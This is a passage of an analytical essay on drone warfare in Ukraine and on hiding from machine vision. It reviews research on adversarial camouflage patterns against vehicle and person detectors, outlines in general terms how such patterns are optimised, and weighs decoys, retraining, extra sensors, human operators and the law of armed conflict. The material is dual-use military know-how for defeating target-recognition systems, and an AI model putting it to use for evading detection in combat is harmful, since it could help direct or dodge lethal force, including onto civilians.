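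Drones have made the contested ground much deeper. Earlier in the war it was at most one or two kilometres deep, according to War on the Rocks. In October 2025 the Russian defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov said in Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) that neither side could mass troops or equipment at the front or in the 10–15 km behind it. The same month, Kirichenko reported that Ukraine was setting up an unmanned "kill zone" 15 km deep and hoped to extend it to 40 km. A year later NPR described a belt 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) wide on either side of the line.

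In February 2026 a commentator in RUSI's *Where do Ukraine and Russia stand on the battlefield after four years* gave a much lower figure, describing a "five kilometre kill zone" where Ukraine tries to station few people. The numbers probably measure different things, because the strip too dangerous for most infantry can be much narrower than the area in which a drone may hit a lorry.

Rob Lee, an analyst who lives in Ukraine, told NPR that in many places the country has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front. They sit underground in groups of two to four, hundreds of yards apart. Their main job is to report Russian movements to drone crews further back, who do most of the killing. At Waterloo, by Öberg's figures, 140,000 men fought within about three and a half miles, or roughly 20,000 per mile on each side. The Ukrainian figure leaves out the drone crews and reserves behind the line,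 but even ten times as many soldiers would be fewer than 100 per mile.

Moving is the most dangerous thing these soldiers do. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that one group needed four hours to walk a kilometre because its members had to hide and wait every time they heard a drone. Darkness covered the tree-builders of the First World War and the tank crews of Operation Bertram, but it now makes moving more dangerous because a warm body stands out to a thermal camera. Tanks and armoured carriers are so easy to find that troops often walk or cycle instead, in some places under nets that keep drones out.

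All this strongly supports what Bousquet wrote about dispersal. It also supports the older link between being seen and being killed, at least inside the belt, since drones cause 70–80% of casualties by Kirichenko's figures. Russian planners are trying to restore movement. NATO Defense College's *A new face of war* reports that they want drones, artificial intelligence and better networks so that they can concentrate fire, instead of men, across the whole depth of the enemy's forces.

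Bousquet's claim that the battlefield is dissolving fits the war in Ukraine less well. Soldiers on both sides know where the front is, and they die in the greatest numbers near it. The armies generally haven't responded to drones by blending into the civilian population. Ukraine has to keep Russian troops out of its territory, which it can't do if its soldiers disperse, so they dig in and stay. Bousquet based his argument on wars in which one side had aircraft and satellites and the other neither could nor needed to hold a continuous line. When both sides can watch and strike, lethal visibility seems to produce a wide, thinly held front.

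Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, comes closer to his forecast. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and launched them at air bases from nearby, damaging 34% of Russia's long-range bombers by Kirichenko's count. As in hypercamouflage, the weapons stayed hidden in ordinary Russian life until the attack, although the attacker was a state that was also defending a conventional front. This kind of hidden warfare can exist alongside conventional war and need not replace it.

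Ukraine also bears on Ford's argument. Two armies have become extraordinarily good at finding and killing single soldiers, and the line has hardly moved.

### Whether the battlefield is transparent

Military writers often call such a front a "transparent battlefield". Some argue that hiding is now of little use. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI and NATO publish analyses on Russian warfare* summarises two reports, one by the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one by the NATO Defense College. Both conclude that drones and satellites have made it impossible to conceal concentrations of troops, and the NATO report adds that this has eliminated surprise.

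*The Illusion of Transparency*, an article on data and military intelligence, disputes the second conclusion. It points out that the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet predicted the end of hiding more than a century ago. It mainly argues that sensors deliver data, while commanders need to know what the enemy intends. Russian sensors had detected Ukrainian troops before they crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, but Russian commanders did not understand their purpose. The Ukrainians seized a stretch of territory and tied down Russian troops for months, and Russia eventually brought in about 12,000 North Korean soldiers.

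Kursk showed that surprise is still possible, but it is weaker evidence that an army could achieve it that way again. The area near the front that drones watch has grown since 2024, and Lee considers it virtually impossible for either side to assemble a large ground force there without drawing fire. Even if an attacker keeps its purpose secret, it may lose the force before it can attack.

Defenders in Ukraine dig on a large scale to obscure where their troops are concentrated, according to RUSI. The trenches themselves need not be concealed, because even if a drone films every one, its operator still has to work out which ones hold soldiers. Ifri, a French research institute, lists "perfection of knowledge" among the illusions that battlefield transparency has produced, and the defenders exploit this illusion with empty trenches.

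## Hiding from machines that recognise targets

Armies increasingly want software to work out what their drones have filmed, such as which trenches hold soldiers. In the post that opened the 2019 symposium, Bousquet wrote that once computers could process images, machines appeared that were "increasingly able to autonomously identify the content of images" and to act on the result. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so, as Mariutti points out, software can analyse it without turning it back into a picture. Armies can therefore detect things without a person looking at the images.

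In the book, Bousquet calls this the "definitive untethering of the human eye from its corporeal shell", a phrase Feuer quotes. He traces the beginning of this untethering to television. In the Second World War, the United States tried television-guided aircraft against the Japanese, without success. In Vietnam it used the Walleye, a television-guided bomb that needed no further steering after release. Belcher considers this separation of sight from the human subject the main anxiety in the book.

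People were deceiving such machines long before today's software. Mariutti quotes Virilio's 1988 description of a decoy that protects ships from radar-guided missiles without deceiving any person. The decoy adds a second, more attractive echo beside the ship's own, and the missile steers for the centre of the two. Within a fraction of a second, that centre moves away from the ship and the missile follows it.

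Bousquet writes on page 173 that camouflage has become "an exercise in signature management", which means controlling everything about an object that a sensor might register. This seems to include adversarial patterns, which are markings computed to make software miss or misidentify an object. But his two symposium posts and the book passages that Mariutti quotes don't mention these patterns, so applying his history to them is an inference.

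### How a pattern lowers a score

Most current detectors are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a detector on photographs in which people have marked the vehicles, adjusting the weights until its output matches the marks. For a new image, the detector produces boxes and scores each one from 0 to 1 for how strongly its contents resemble a vehicle. It reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pattern that lowers a lorry's score from 0.6 to 0.4 stops the detector from reporting the lorry, even though it is still plainly visible in the image.

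The mathematics used to train a network also helps someone who wants to hide from it. Training uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the output. Someone with a copy of the network can keep the weights fixed and calculate how a small change in each patch of colour would alter the score. Making many small changes in the right direction produces the pattern.

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail from another angle, so designers average over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. If *s*(*p*, *v*) is the score of a vehicle that carries pattern *p* in view *v*, they look for the pattern that makes the average as small as possible:

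minimise over *p*: average over *v* of *s*(*p*, *v*)

A low average can still include views in which the pattern fails, and the vehicle's crew can't choose where the drone will be. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the effect of this compromise in simulation in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Printable patterns each fitted to one aerial image succeeded in all 24 test cases, while a single pattern meant to work for every vehicle and view succeeded in ten.

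An enemy will usually keep its software secret, but this may offer little protection against being fooled. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a simple program that labelled small images with 73% accuracy. Digital changes to the images cut this to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the program, and to 18% when the attacker had to guess its design and collect separate training images.

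Dazzle painting also left its object in plain view and tried to spoil an estimate, but nobody could calculate what a submarine commander would perceive, so the painters had to judge by eye. Software and people also make different mistakes. The RAND report mentions a 3D-printed turtle whose markings made a vision program label it a rifle, an error no human would make. People notice such markings at once, so *VFACamou* (2026) proposes clothing patterns meant to deceive both software and human observers. Commanders also differed in experience, whereas identical copies of a program respond identically to the same image, so a pattern that defeats one copy can defeat them all until someone updates them.

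### Tests on digital images

The highest success rates come from tests in which researchers paste the pattern into an image file. In *Vision Transformers*, a study led from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested four vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into a grid of squares and compares all the squares with one another. This design had been thought to make the networks harder to fool. The team trained each network to tell pictures of people from pictures without people, then added a patch with creases like those in clothing. The networks missed between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people.

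Those figures probably overstate what a patterned jacket could do. The patches measured 30–60% of the image size, and the study included no random patterns of the same size for comparison, so the detector may have missed some people only because the patch covered them. Shrestha and colleagues did make that comparison for vehicle detectors in simulation. Between half and nine-tenths of their apparent successes also occurred with an ordinary decal of the same size.

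In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) asked whether software could find the patches themselves. Van Etten added 24 of them to drone photographs of cars, vans, lorries and buses, and measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones. The vehicle detector scored 0.55 without patches and 0.38 on average with them. A second detector, trained to look for patches, scored 0.68, so the patches were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to detect.

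But the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two small grey patches, one of which also cut the vehicle detector's score to 0.25. Van Etten thought they escaped detection because the patch detector had trained on coloured patches. That can't be the whole explanation, since two of the ten training patches were also labelled grey. Still, the result shows that the patch detector could be evaded too, as Bousquet would expect.

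### Printed patterns on vehicles

In digital tests, the RAND team's patches reduced detection to almost nothing for all three programs. The team then fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). The patches disrupted the software at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 m), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take patterns at least as big as football fields.

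They also argued that a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still expose a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, one failure in a hundred does give that figure. But successive frames look nearly the same, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next, and failures may come in clusters with long gaps between them.

Three papers from 2026 report physical tests, with very different results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, describe printed patterns on and around three real cars, viewed from 40 to 60 m above. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would sometimes miss it. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018. The measurements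 may not be new either, since the table that gives them cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues.

Strips around the car worked best in the digital tests, but on real cars outdoors, a sheet on the roof generally did better. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position weakened the strips, while the roof sheet always moved with the car.

Shrestha and colleagues found no effect in their physical test. They photographed two die-cast model vehicles with printed decals. Twenty-one of the pictures were equivalent to views from about 21 to 49 m up, within the range of heights they had simulated, and the software found the vehicle in every one. If a pattern works with probability *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹, which drops to 5% when *p* is 13.3%. The true success rate is therefore probably below 13.3%, but the test can't rule out the 12.1% the simulation had predicted.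 The 13.3% limit may be too low, because the pictures came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35%.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports the opposite result. In its test, a projector cast camouflage patterns onto 3D-printed vehicles 18 cm long, and the detector missed every one. The test used few images, and a projector, unlike a roof decal, can light a whole model exactly as the designer intends.

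None of these experiments tested a full-size military vehicle against a current military detector, so they can't establish how well the patterns would work in war. Their results on distance are more consistent. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, which used software that labels each pixel of an image, the pattern succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 m and 4% from 50–63 m. It never succeeded when the camera angle was more than 60° off the vertical. A patterned roof is therefore a poor defence against a distant reconnaissance aircraft, but it might still affect a small drone in the last moments of its approach.

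### Retraining and extra sensors

Once an army knows about a deception, it can add examples of it to its detector's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on radar images of military vehicles. They added a simulated corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that returns a very strong echo, to each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. After retraining on images with reflectors, it recovered to 56%.

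An army may find it harder to notice that its software has been deceived than to fix it, because a hidden vehicle triggers no alarm. The RAND report estimates that an army can develop a fix in days to weeks and send it out as a software update within hours, but that the time it needs to spot the deception depends on luck and on how often people check. Van Etten's grey patches also show that retraining protects mainly against patterns similar to those in the training set.

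Extra sensors make hiding harder because printed colours have no effect on radar, and a reflector that confuses radar may be easy to see on camera. But several sensors help only if the software combines their data well. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movements, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote would not have saved her, since two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly. Similarly, a disguise that only made the software keep changing its classification of a target might defeat a badly designed weapon, even if every sensor still detected the target.

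### Machine-guided drones in Ukraine

Neither side in Ukraine was using drones with artificial intelligence at scale in June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The most common form of machine vision was lock-on, in which an operator chose a target, the drone stored its image, and software steered the drone towards it even if jamming cut the radio link. This is close to what the Walleye did in Vietnam, though on a much cheaper aircraft.

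Automatic target recognition often went wrong. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target 500 m away. Both armies instead built more fibre-optic drones, which rely on a human to recognise targets.

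A few systems were more autonomous. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist described Russian drones that reportedly found, classified and selected targets, then struck them without an operator's approval. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. That month Ukraine announced a carrier drone that could take two attack drones up to 300 km and find targets by itself, but it was also still in trials.

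Drone software changes within months, so these reports describe the minimum that such machines can do in late 2026. According to NPR, human crews still did most of the killing along the front in 2026.

The Institute for the Study of War gives no success rates for decoys, nets or smoke against these drones, so we have to infer their value from how the drones work. Nets physically stop the drone, whatever its software has recognised. Smoke can break a lock by hiding the target from an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera may still detect a hot engine through it. Adversarial patterns look least useful against lock-on. The operator has already recognised the vehicle, and the software only follows a stored image without classifying it, so a pattern that would lower its "vehicle" score does not help. A bold pattern could even make the vehicle easier to follow.

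Decoys are more promising, especially against drones that choose their own targets. A dummy with the right outline and enough heat should score highly with software trained on real tanks, and its builders don't need access to that software. If three convincing dummies stand near each tank, a drone that can't tell them apart will pick the tank one time in four. The RAND report left decoys for later research, but noted that false alarms could take up the time of the analysts who check them. The Lancet that hit the debris shows that such software can mistake an object for a target even when nobody has built a decoy.

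### What a human operator would catch

Bousquet sympathises with campaigners who want to restrict autonomous weapons, but thinks they may be "misdiagnosing the nature of the problem". Most of their proposals call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. He asks what control means when operators are part of a system of sensors and screens that shapes what they perceive and how they act.

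Whether an operator would catch a deception depends on whether it hides a target or imitates one. In RAND's scenario, analysts review only the images in which software has already found something. If a pattern hides a vehicle from the software, the analysts never see the image, even though they would have recognised the vehicle at once. A decoy's image does reach the operator, but the operator sees it through the same camera as the software, and dummies deceive people too. Operation Bertram misled trained interpreters who could study their photographs at length, while a drone pilot may have a few seconds of video.

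The operator is most useful when a marking makes software confuse one kind of vehicle with another, as some of Van Etten's patches were meant to do. A person with a sharp picture and enough time should still recognise a bus. But lock-on is largely meant for when jamming has cut the video link, and by then nobody can correct an error like the Lancet's.

Bousquet is therefore right that an operator's presence guarantees little. But his questions do not show that control is meaningless, because an army can decide what its operators see. It could have analysts check a random sample of the images in which software found nothing, and require confirmation from a different kind of sensor before a strike. Both measures would catch deceptions that an operator would miss by looking at the same picture again.

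Deception can also direct fire onto civilians, for example if an army sets up a dummy missile launcher beside a block of flats, or finds a marking that makes enemy software classify buses as troop carriers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses of war, including camouflage and decoys, as long as they break no other rule of the law of armed conflict. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection. That ban covers fighters who pose as civilians in order to attack, as in hypercamouflage. It does not cover the dummy launcher, which makes a protected place look like a target. But the Protocol also obliges armies to take constant care to spare civilians, and to protect those under their control from the dangers of military operations as far as feasible, and a decoy beside a block of flats is hard to reconcile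 with either duty. It is less clear that the deceiver has "attacked" the residents when the enemy's weapon kills them, since the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The side that fires must still do everything feasible to verify its target, so it could also be in breach if it relied on software it knew was easy to fool.
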